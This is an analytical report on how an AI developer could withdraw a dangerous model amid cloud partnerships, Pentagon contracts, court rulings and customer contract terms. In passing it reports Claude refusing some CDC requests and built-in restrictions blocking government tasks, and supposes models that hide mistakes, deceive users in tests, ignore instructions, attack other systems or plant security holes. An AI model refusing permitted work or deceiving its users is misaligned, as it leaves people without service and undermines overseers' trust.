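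Such an agreement may still exist, and it may include a right of withdrawal. US securities rules generally let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends on them heavily. Anthropic may have decided that these rules allowed it to leave out its distribution agreements.

Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish. It marked each gap with "[***]" and cited a rule that covers information a company treats as confidential and not material. The missing details include chip prices, the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's funding and the revenue targets tied to Google's.

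Google's revenue targets could discourage Anthropic from withdrawing a dangerous model. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to these targets. Suppose Anthropic discovers, a month before it has to meet a target, that its best-selling model is dangerous. Withdrawing the model could reduce Anthropic's revenue and therefore its access to some of Google's money, which would put pressure on Anthropic even if Google did not object to the withdrawal. Because Anthropic redacted the targets, outsiders cannot tell how likely this is, or whether a withdrawal for safety would excuse a missed target.

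In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its S-1 filing to risks. Anthropic warns that its models could act harmfully at scale without human involvement, and that the damage from a catastrophe may be more than any single insurer can cover. It also says its dispute with the Pentagon may lead some customers to demand extra contractual protection. If those customers obtained guaranteed access to a named model, Anthropic would have less freedom to withdraw it.

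The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic wanted to reassure investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he argues that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a withdrawal that costs billions may surprise shareholders who relied on the filing.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic added text on AI safety when it amended the filing on 2 November. Anyone who wants to know what Anthropic has told investors about restricting its models should therefore read the later versions of the filing too.

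### Products that resell or embed the model

If a coding tool sends all its Claude requests to Anthropic's API, Anthropic can remove a model for every user of the tool without the toolmaker's consent.

Many toolmakers have good reason to buy the same model from several suppliers. If Anthropic's API has an outage, their software can send requests to Bedrock or Google Cloud instead. But if a developer withdrew a dangerous model only from its own API, the same rerouting would keep the model in use, and programmers might not notice the switch. The developer and its cloud partners therefore need to withdraw the model at about the same time, or the developer must first ask toolmakers to turn off rerouting.

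A tool may also let users connect their own accounts, as Windsurf did after Anthropic restricted its access. Those users might still be able to use the model after the tool removes it from its menu, but they would lose access if it were shut down on every platform, because their accounts depend on a server that someone else controls.

Resellers make it harder to warn people about a withdrawal. A reseller may rename the model or include it in a larger subscription, so the final customer may not realise that the developer's announcement concerns a product they use. In its terms for schools, Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without its express approval. A developer with such a rule could approve only resellers that agree to pass on emergency notices, accept immediate withdrawal and provide a contact who can be reached at night.

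Even a complete shutdown does not remove what the model has already produced. If a coding model has been putting security holes into software, those holes remain until someone fixes them. The toolmaker would have to work out which code the model wrote and tell its customers to check it, which is much easier if the tool has recorded which model answered each request.

### Why a cloud partner might resist, or press for removal

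From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned roughly 44% of its revenue through cloud platforms, compared with 11% in 2023, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fees Anthropic paid for these sales rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, so the cloud companies together received at least $15 million a day in fees. Those fees cover every Claude model, so withdrawing one model would cost the cloud companies only part of this income, particularly if customers moved to another Claude model on the same platform.

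Amazon and Google have far more at stake as shareholders. At Anthropic's IPO price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion, more than the three cloud companies would earn in fees in 100 days at that minimum rate.

A sudden withdrawal might frighten investors, so Amazon could ask Anthropic to try a filter first. But a disaster caused by Claude would probably do far more damage to the share price, which would be a reason to remove the model at once. Amazon's decision would depend heavily on whether it believed Anthropic's evidence, so Anthropic should be ready to share its test results with Amazon's safety staff as well as its sales contacts.

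Withdrawing a model would not reduce what Anthropic owes for computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud companies would keep most of their income from Anthropic, while Anthropic would be paying for machines that brought in less revenue than it had expected. It could use some of them to run a fallback model.

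Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of the company's revenue in 2025, so losing even one of them after withdrawing a model could be expensive.

Cloud companies also collect much of the money customers owe Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million it was owed, according to 龙. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow. That threat is weaker now, because Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand by October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, and could afford both a long dispute with a cloud partner and a long withdrawal.

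A cloud company may also want a model removed before its developer does. Its own systems may be at risk, governments may be pressuring it, or it may fear lawsuits from people the model has harmed. Amazon helped prompt the government order of June 2026. Under its customer terms, AWS can also stop offering another company's model on Bedrock without notice, though its agreement with Anthropic may limit this.

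Commercial rivalry complicates such a request. Google sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has its own Nova models. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports. A cloud company could be right about the danger and still profit from the removal of a competitor's model. The developer can reasonably ask to see the evidence and ask whether the cloud company has tested its own models for the same ability.

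Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they cannot vote down a withdrawal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who withdrew a dangerous model at great expense would therefore have a good defense if shareholders complained.

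## Government and defence contracts

The US government can keep using a model that its developer wants to withdraw. Developers cannot reach their models on classified networks. If a developer withdraws a model elsewhere against the government's wishes, the government can bar the company from federal work. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The court's reasoning could extend to a developer that merely reserves the right to withdraw a model for safety.

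### Why a government is harder to cut off

A government office that loses a model must approve a replacement before using it, which can take a long time for classified work, while a software firm can often switch to a rival's model the same day. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and the cloud companies also test each new version of Claude before anyone may use it in operations. If Anthropic withdrew a model before its successor had passed these tests, users would be limited to whatever else the Pentagon had already approved.

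Government buyers can also negotiate for continuity, as they did when OpenAI agreed not to reduce its services materially without their consent.

The government may also try to compel a developer to keep supplying a model. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its usual restrictions, but he did not do so. A developer under such an order would have to defy the government to withdraw a dangerous model, whereas a binding order to stop supplying a model usually protects the developer from its customers' claims.

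Many government offices can stop using a model quickly when their own leaders order it. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, which suggests it had no list of those dependencies when the order came. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude.

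These removals are encouraging evidence that a civilian agency can keep working after a model is suddenly withdrawn. They are weaker evidence about the military, which had the longest transition and probably the most to lose.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

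Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

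Although neither restriction concerns withdrawing a model, the Pentagon came to fear that a company that objected to some uses of its software might also disable it. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would shut its software down, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

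Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in that operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. The episode still shows how a developer's questions about a mission can damage trust in its software. If the developer later reports a technical danger, military officials may suspect a political motive.

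On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer sent a memo ordering staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny dates the memo to 6 March.

Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to supply Claude for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If Anthropic had discovered a serious danger in Claude that spring, it would have had to withdraw the model from a customer that had called the company a security threat but insisted that it continue its services.

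The designation was narrower than Hegseth's first announcement, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later accepted that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article from the law firm Wiley.

### Whether Anthropic can switch off Claude on classified systems

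The California court rejected the claim, made in Michael's memo of 2 March, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence, and the court concluded that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access". By then, the government had backed away from the claim.

The court record describes how the arrangement works:

1. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
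2. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model and decide whether to approve it. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. The installed model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.
4. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon has to test and install it.

Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's requests to Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring software cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

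To withdraw a model from these systems, Anthropic has to persuade the Pentagon or the contractor to remove it. Unless the Pentagon reports problems to Anthropic, any warning that the model is dangerous will probably come from the company's own tests or its commercial customers rather than from military use.

Other developers face the same difficulty on *air-gapped* systems, which have no connection to the internet. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run this way on a customer's premises. Even if Google has a contractual right to discontinue a Gemini model on such a system, it cannot do so remotely. Someone on site has to delete the model or block access to it.

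The technical details matter less when the government uses a model over an ordinary connection, because whoever operates the model can switch it off. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A developer should list its government customers by the system they use, because the same department may have a hosted model in one office and an isolated copy in another.

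### How two courts reached different results

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A 2010 law on sensitive defence systems, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
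| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data theft or other manipulation |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2-1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had acted without proper procedure or adequate reasons. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

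The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September it ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

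Katsas answered Anthropic's point about the missing "kill switch" by arguing that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". His argument therefore does not depend on Anthropic being able to interfere with an installed copy. A military that needs up-to-date models has to keep going back to the developer, which can build its own limits into the next version.

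This is a reasonable point about dependence but a weaker argument about sudden failure, because the Pentagon tests every new version before using it and so has a chance to notice new restrictions and keep the old model. Testing may still miss a restriction that appears only in rare situations, and an old model becomes less useful as rivals and adversaries obtain better ones.

The two judges in the majority also rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim. They found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, as the timeline of the negotiations showed. The Pentagon had known Anthropic's views on AI safety for years and had kept giving it work. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the timeline.

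Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 law show that Congress was concerned with deception and subversion, and that a supplier that openly enforces restrictions in its contract engages in neither. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### What the appeals ruling could mean for a safety withdrawal

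The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product at any stage from its design to its "retirement" in order to "deny" its use. The majority read these words broadly, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association. The majority also held that good intentions make no difference.

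A developer that withdraws a dangerous model controls its retirement and declines to let customers use it, so on this reading the right to withdraw a model for safety could itself be a supply-chain risk. If a developer's defence contract let it stop a hosted model immediately when tests revealed a severe danger, a future Secretary could argue that the clause creates exactly the uncertainty the court described, and exclude the company before it had ever used the clause.

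There are three reasons why this might not happen:

- *The law permits an exclusion but does not require one.* The Secretary must first determine in writing that it is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A contract that guarantees a tested replacement would be an obvious less intrusive measure. However, the court readily accepted that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining each use of Claude.
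- *The case concerned a clause the Pentagon had rejected.* A department that has agreed to a withdrawal clause would find it harder to call that clause a threat. This is only partial protection, because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions, and had even given the company its security clearance, before it decided that they were dangerous.
- *The full appeals court may change the ruling.* If it adopts Henderson's reading, a withdrawal that a developer announces openly and explains honestly should fall outside the law.

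On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer had earlier told the judges that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

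The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Until the court acts, developers negotiating defence contracts should assume that the broad reading applies.

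The ruling may affect developers that never go to court. A company that wants Pentagon work can avoid the risk by leaving a withdrawal clause out of its offer, and its competitors then have a reason to do the same. The clause is most likely to stay in contracts if the Pentagon asks for it or all the large developers insist on similar wording.

### The clauses the government wants

The Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, have both sought broader rights over the AI they use.

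| Clause | Where it appears | Status | Effect on a withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Any lawful use" | Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 | An instruction to Pentagon staff; binds a developer once its contract includes the clause | Removes the developer's limits on use, but does not by itself require it to keep supplying a model |
| Irrevocable licence for "any lawful" purpose | GSA draft, March 2026 | Proposed, then cut back in June | Could prevent the developer from taking a model back |
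| No refusals based on the developer's own policies | GSA draft, March 2026 | Proposed; GSA issued a revised draft in June | Could rule out safety filters that the law does not require |
| Written notice and time to fix a breach before termination for cause | GSA draft, June 2026 | Proposed as of June | Gives a developer time to supply a replacement |
| Cap on liability for decommissioning | GSA draft, June 2026 | Proposed as of June | Could limit the cost if the government has to remove a system |
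| Consent before a material reduction in services | OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, April 2026 | In force | May require consent to remove a model |

Hegseth's instruction covers every Pentagon contract for AI services. A developer could accept it and still reserve a right to withdraw a dangerous model, because permission to use a product for any lawful purpose does not guarantee that the product will always exist. A careful developer would put that right in writing, since the Pentagon may assume that Hegseth's phrase "full, unrestricted access" includes continued access.

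GSA's March draft would have caused much more trouble because it required an irrevocable licence and barred AI systems from refusing work based on a supplier's "discretionary policies" (Gibson Dunn, 2026). If a developer learned that its model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, adding a filter might breach the contract, because a voluntary safety framework looks like a discretionary policy. If the developer withdrew the model instead, the government could cite the irrevocable licence. To justify either step, the developer would need a law that required it.

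GSA intended the clause for all its contracts for AI capabilities, according to the draft text of its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed the clause later in March and extended the comment period. Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write that industry objected to the unlimited licence, among other things.

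On 17 June GSA published a new version in which it retreated from the sweeping licence and added protections for suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This version was also only a proposal, and Venable (2026) described what it would require "if finalized". An agency may have negotiated terms based on either draft, so a developer that sells to civilian agencies should check the wording of its own contract.

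Much less is public about OpenAI's and Google's agreements with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a defence deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and the Pentagon reportedly accepted a "safety layer" in that deal. Amodei dismissed this to his staff as "safety theater", according to a press report cited in the California ruling, but he was an angry competitor, so his remark is poor evidence of the contract's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. If those suppliers have accepted "any lawful use", they may still have kept the right to change safeguards or withdraw a model, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

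### How to protect both an operation and the public

The Pentagon's concern about continuity is legitimate. A military team might be using a model to sort reports during an evacuation when the developer learns that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. Withdrawing the model immediately may cause the team to lose track of people it is trying to rescue. A commander might sensibly prefer to keep it for another night and have staff check its answers.

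The developer also has a legitimate concern, because it may know that the model has deceived its users in hundreds of tests, while the commander has seen only useful answers. Each has information that the other lacks, and secrecy makes that information hard to share.

The right response depends on the type of danger. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is an urgent problem on a public website, but probably a smaller one on a closed network with vetted users. The developer could withdraw it from the public and let the military phase it out more slowly. A model that ignores instructions or attacks other systems may be most dangerous on a military network, where it could have access to weapons or secret plans, so the military has its own strong reasons to stop using it.

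The Pentagon could keep a second approved model installed on each important network and regularly practise switching to it. An installed model does not change by itself, so an older one should still behave as it did in testing. The Pentagon would have to pay for extra machines, since an isolated network cannot rent more capacity in an emergency. The second model should preferably come from another developer, because two models from the same company may share a flaw. This is the most useful measure, and it also protects the military if a supplier goes bankrupt or suffers a cyberattack.

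A contract should give one side the decision on whether a model keeps running, with a deadline. A joint decision gives somebody a veto. If the model may run only while both sides agree, the developer can stop a military operation. Michael objected to something similar, saying Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their restrictions. If both sides must agree to stop the model, the Pentagon can keep a dangerous one running, as it already can on classified networks.

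A better arrangement for isolated systems would require the developer to warn a named official at any hour and hand over its evidence. The official would have to decide within, say, 12 hours whether to stop, restrict or keep the model, and would have to record the reasons. If the government kept the model, it would accept responsibility for any resulting harm. The developer would need staff with security clearances to discuss what the model was doing.

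This arrangement relies heavily on the official's judgment. Someone in the middle of an operation will always be tempted to keep the model, and secrecy makes poor decisions hard to detect. The contract could make any decision to continue expire after a few days unless a more senior official renewed it, and could require a confidential report to Congress. The 2010 supply-chain law already requires the Secretary to notify congressional committees before excluding a supplier, so there is precedent for a similar report about a model known to be dangerous.

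For hosted models, the developer could keep the right to stop access immediately, except for systems whose sudden loss could lead to deaths. Those systems would get a fixed period to switch. The Pentagon would have to list them in advance and keep the list short. It would exclude uses such as drafting job advertisements with Claude, which an office can manage without for a week.

The Pentagon is most likely to resist a withdrawal right if it suspects that the developer could use it to block operations the developer dislikes. The contract can reduce this fear by allowing withdrawal only when test results or recorded incidents show a severe fault or dangerous ability in the model, and by stating that disapproval of a mission is not a ground for withdrawal. A developer that also wants to prohibit certain missions, as Anthropic did, should put that prohibition in a separate clause, so that the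 safety right can survive if the two sides fail to agree about the missions.

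## What business customers can claim when a model disappears

A business customer that loses a model overnight will usually recover only a small part of its losses. The standard contracts exclude lost profits and cap most other claims at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If an emergency exception covers the withdrawal, the customer may get no money. Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate better terms, and EU rules require banks to ask for some of these terms.

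### Service credits

A service credit is a discount on future bills that a provider owes when its service is down too often. All three cloud companies offer credits for AI models, but removing a model probably does not count as downtime under their definitions.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those "available on Amazon Bedrock" | Those Azure sells itself, except previews | Gemini only |
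| What counts as a failure | A 500 error | An error code, "such as" one in the 500s | An error in the 500s on a valid request |
| Largest credit, as a share of the month's bill for the service | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Credits are the only remedy for | Any failure to provide Bedrock | Any performance or availability issue | Missing the service targets |

Web servers normally return error codes in the 500s for their own failures and codes in the 400s, such as 404 ("not found"), for things that no longer exist. A removed model therefore doesn't qualify for a claim under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), both because it returns an error in the 400s instead of the 500s and because it is no longer available on Bedrock. AWS also counts any five minutes in which a customer sends no requests as fully available, so a customer that switches off its broken software is recorded as having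 perfect service.

The customer has a slightly better argument against Microsoft, because its definition of an error code is open-ended (Microsoft, 2025). But Microsoft excludes problems caused by government action or by a customer ignoring advice to change how it uses the service. An email telling customers to move to another model might trigger that second exclusion. According to Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)*, customers get nothing for a problem outside the definition of downtime.

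Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* counts only requests that would normally succeed, and a request for a withdrawn model normally fails. But the narrower wording in the last row of the table lets Google's customers argue that withdrawing a model without the promised notice is a separate breach, for which they can still claim damages. AWS's wording leaves much less room for that argument.

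Anthropic promises no level of uptime in its standard commercial terms, so its direct customers have no credits to claim unless they negotiated them. OpenAI's customers have a stronger claim if they reserved capacity, because *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime on "one specific model snapshot". OpenAI would struggle to argue that a different model meets that promise.

### Prepaid fees and reserved capacity

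Anthropic and OpenAI both sell prepaid credits for using their models, and neither normally refunds them. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), credits expire after a year, or immediately if the customer closes its account, so a customer that leaves because a model was withdrawn loses its balance. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) also set a one-year limit and allow refunds only where the law requires them. For ChatGPT credits, OpenAI says it may refund an unused balance after a "confirmed OpenAI service failure", but OpenAI would presumably decide whether a deliberate withdrawal counts as one.

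Credits keep their value if the customer can use another of the developer's models. For example, a firm that summarises leases can probably switch to an older model and use its remaining credits on that.

Reserved capacity is harder to reuse because the customer bought it for a particular model. OpenAI charges $750 a day for one unit of GPT-5.5 capacity, with a 30-day minimum. A customer that bought ten units for 30 days and lost the model after one day would have paid $225,000 and used $7,500 of it. AWS sells one-month and three-month reservations on Bedrock and bills them monthly (*Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier*, 2025). A customer that loses its model early in a three-month reservation could dispute the remaining bills, but AWS requires payment "without setoff or counterclaim", so the customer may not deduct what it thinks AWS owes.

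Some OpenAI customers commit to spending a minimum amount over the life of their contract. If the contract ends early, the unpaid part becomes due at once, unless the customer ended it because of OpenAI's breach. A customer that leaves because OpenAI has made the service materially worse is using a different termination right, and would apparently still owe the rest. To avoid paying it, the customer would have to give notice of a serious breach and wait 30 days for OpenAI to fix the problem. If an emergency exception allowed OpenAI to withdraw the model, the withdrawal was not a breach, and the customer's spending commitment still applies.

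### Damages, exclusions and the cap

To win damages, a customer must show that the developer broke a promise and that the breach caused its losses. Proving a promise is hardest against Anthropic, because its notice page may not be part of the contract.

The customer can also claim only for losses caused by the missing notice. A developer that promised 60 days' notice could lawfully have retired the model on day 61, and the customer would have had to pay for a replacement anyway. The customer can therefore claim the extra cost of switching in a hurry and the harm done during those 60 days.

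The standard contracts exclude liability for most of that harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all exclude lost profits. Anthropic also lists the cost of buying a substitute among the losses it won't pay for. Courts often treat that cost as a direct loss, however, and a customer could argue that it is still recoverable because Anthropic's list gives examples of *indirect* losses. OpenAI does not list substitutes. AWS has the strongest protection, because it also excludes liability for "unavailability" of its services, apart from service credits.

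Anthropic also accepts no liability for "any damage, liabilities, losses" that result from suspending a customer, but this covers only suspensions on the grounds listed in its contract, and public safety isn't one of them. A customer could therefore claim nothing if Anthropic withdrew a model because a government order prohibited it, but Anthropic might have to rely on its general exclusions and cap if it withdrew the model because it judged that the public was in danger. The lack of a safety ground affects how much Anthropic would have to pay, as well as whether it has the right to suspend.

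Any remaining claim is subject to the liability cap. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer that signed up in November and lost its model in December could recover at most about a month's fees. AWS counts only payments for the services that caused the loss. If a company spends $20 million a year with AWS, including $1 million on Bedrock, only the $1 million counts toward the cap for a loss caused by Bedrock.

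#### Whether a deliberate withdrawal lifts the cap

OpenAI's cap and its exclusion of lost profits do not apply to "gross negligence or willful misconduct". The exception to the cap is still in the terms that took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). A customer could argue that switching the model off was willful misconduct, because OpenAI did it on purpose, knowing that it had promised six months' notice.

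OpenAI should win that argument if it acted honestly. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), New York's highest court read similar wording as covering a party that intends to harm the other, not one that breaks a contract out of economic self-interest. A developer that withdraws a model to protect the public has a better motive than economic self-interest. But California law governs most of OpenAI's contracts, and California courts don't have to follow New York's. A company planning for emergencies would be wise to remove the doubt by stating in its contracts that a good-faith safety withdrawal isn't willful misconduct.

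Anthropic's cap has no such exception. California law does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for deliberately injuring someone, but the state's supreme court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule does not stop companies from limiting damages for a pure breach of contract. Anthropic's cap would therefore probably still apply if the company withdrew a model intentionally.

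### A hypothetical claim for $5 million

Suppose a company has paid a developer $1.2 million for one model over the past 12 months, including $300,000 for credits it has not yet used. The developer withdraws the model overnight, and none of its other models suits the company. In addition to the credits, the company claims losses of $5 million: $4.4 million in lost profits and $600,000 for moving its software to another model. It would have spent $400,000 of that $600,000 even with proper notice.

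| Part of the claim | Amount claimed | Withdrawal breaches the contract | Emergency exception applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unused credits | $300,000 | $300,000, as payment for a service it never received | Nothing, unless the contract or the law requires a refund |
| Moving costs it would have paid anyway | $400,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Extra cost of moving in a hurry | $200,000 | Up to $200,000; Anthropic would dispute it | Nothing |
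| Lost profits | $4,400,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | $5,300,000 | $300,000 to $500,000 | Usually nothing |

The $1.2 million cap does not affect this result, because the exclusions have already reduced the claim below it. If an arbitrator decided that some of the lost profits were a direct loss, the company could recover more, but only up to the cap, which is about 23% of its claim. If the contract had OpenAI's exception and the arbitrator found willful misconduct, the company could recover as much as $4.9 million, which is everything except the moving costs it would have paid anyway.

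An emergency exception is therefore worth $300,000 to $500,000 to the developer in the likely case, and much more in the unlikely one. Most of the likely amount is the customer's own prepayment. To get customers to accept the exception, a developer could offer to refund unused credits whenever it invokes it. The developer would give up money it would find hard to justify keeping, but would still avoid the larger risks.

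### What regulated customers add

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. It covers their contracts for technology services, which would include access to a hosted AI model. The strictest rules apply when a service supports a "critical or important" function. They would probably apply to a bank that uses Claude to screen payments for fraud, but not to one that uses it to tidy up meeting notes.

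For critical functions, a bank needs a documented and tested exit plan, including alternatives it can move to without disrupting its business. It must also obtain certain terms from its supplier:

- The bank can end the contract in listed situations, such as a significant breach by the supplier or evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages its technology risks.
- The contract sets minimum notice periods for termination.
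- The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service.
- When the contract ends, the supplier keeps providing the service during an "adequate" transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.

The transition period is the main obstacle to withdrawing a model overnight. DORA doesn't specify its length, but if a developer has promised a bank six months with no exception for safety, withdrawing the model tomorrow could breach that promise. The developer might avoid this by supplying a fallback model. DORA requires the supplier to continue the function or service, and the developer could argue that fraud screening by an older, safer model is still the same function. The developer would be better off having the contract say so, and the bank would need to test the older model in advance.

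These duties fall on the bank. A supervisor can penalise a bank for signing a contract without the required terms, but the developer owes the bank only what it agreed to. DORA also does not remove the cap on damages. It directly affects suppliers mainly through EU oversight of "critical" technology providers. The first list of these providers, published in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Overseers can inspect the listed companies and make recommendations, so a cloud partner may have to explain to them how it would handle a model's sudden withdrawal.

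Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has directly required cloud providers to let customers switch to another provider, but it doesn't address the withdrawal of a model. The contract may require no more than two months' notice from the customer, and the provider must then normally complete the switch within 30 days while keeping the service running. A hosted model probably falls under the Act's broad definition of cloud services, though versions offered only for testing do not.

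The Act does not require a provider to keep a model available, because withdrawing it does not prevent customers from switching. A customer that had already begun to switch would have a better case, because the provider's duty to maintain the service would have started. The Act also lets departing customers take their data, including their requests and the model's answers, but not the model itself, because the right excludes the provider's trade secrets.

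### Do contracts prevent a withdrawal?

Damages come too late to stop a developer from switching off a model. Anthropic's customers must try for 45 days to settle a dispute before starting arbitration, and OpenAI's must try for 60. Both companies prohibit class actions, so each customer has to bring its own case, although OpenAI's terms group similar claims into batches of up to 50. Many customers with a $200,000 claim would decide that arbitration wasn't worth the trouble.

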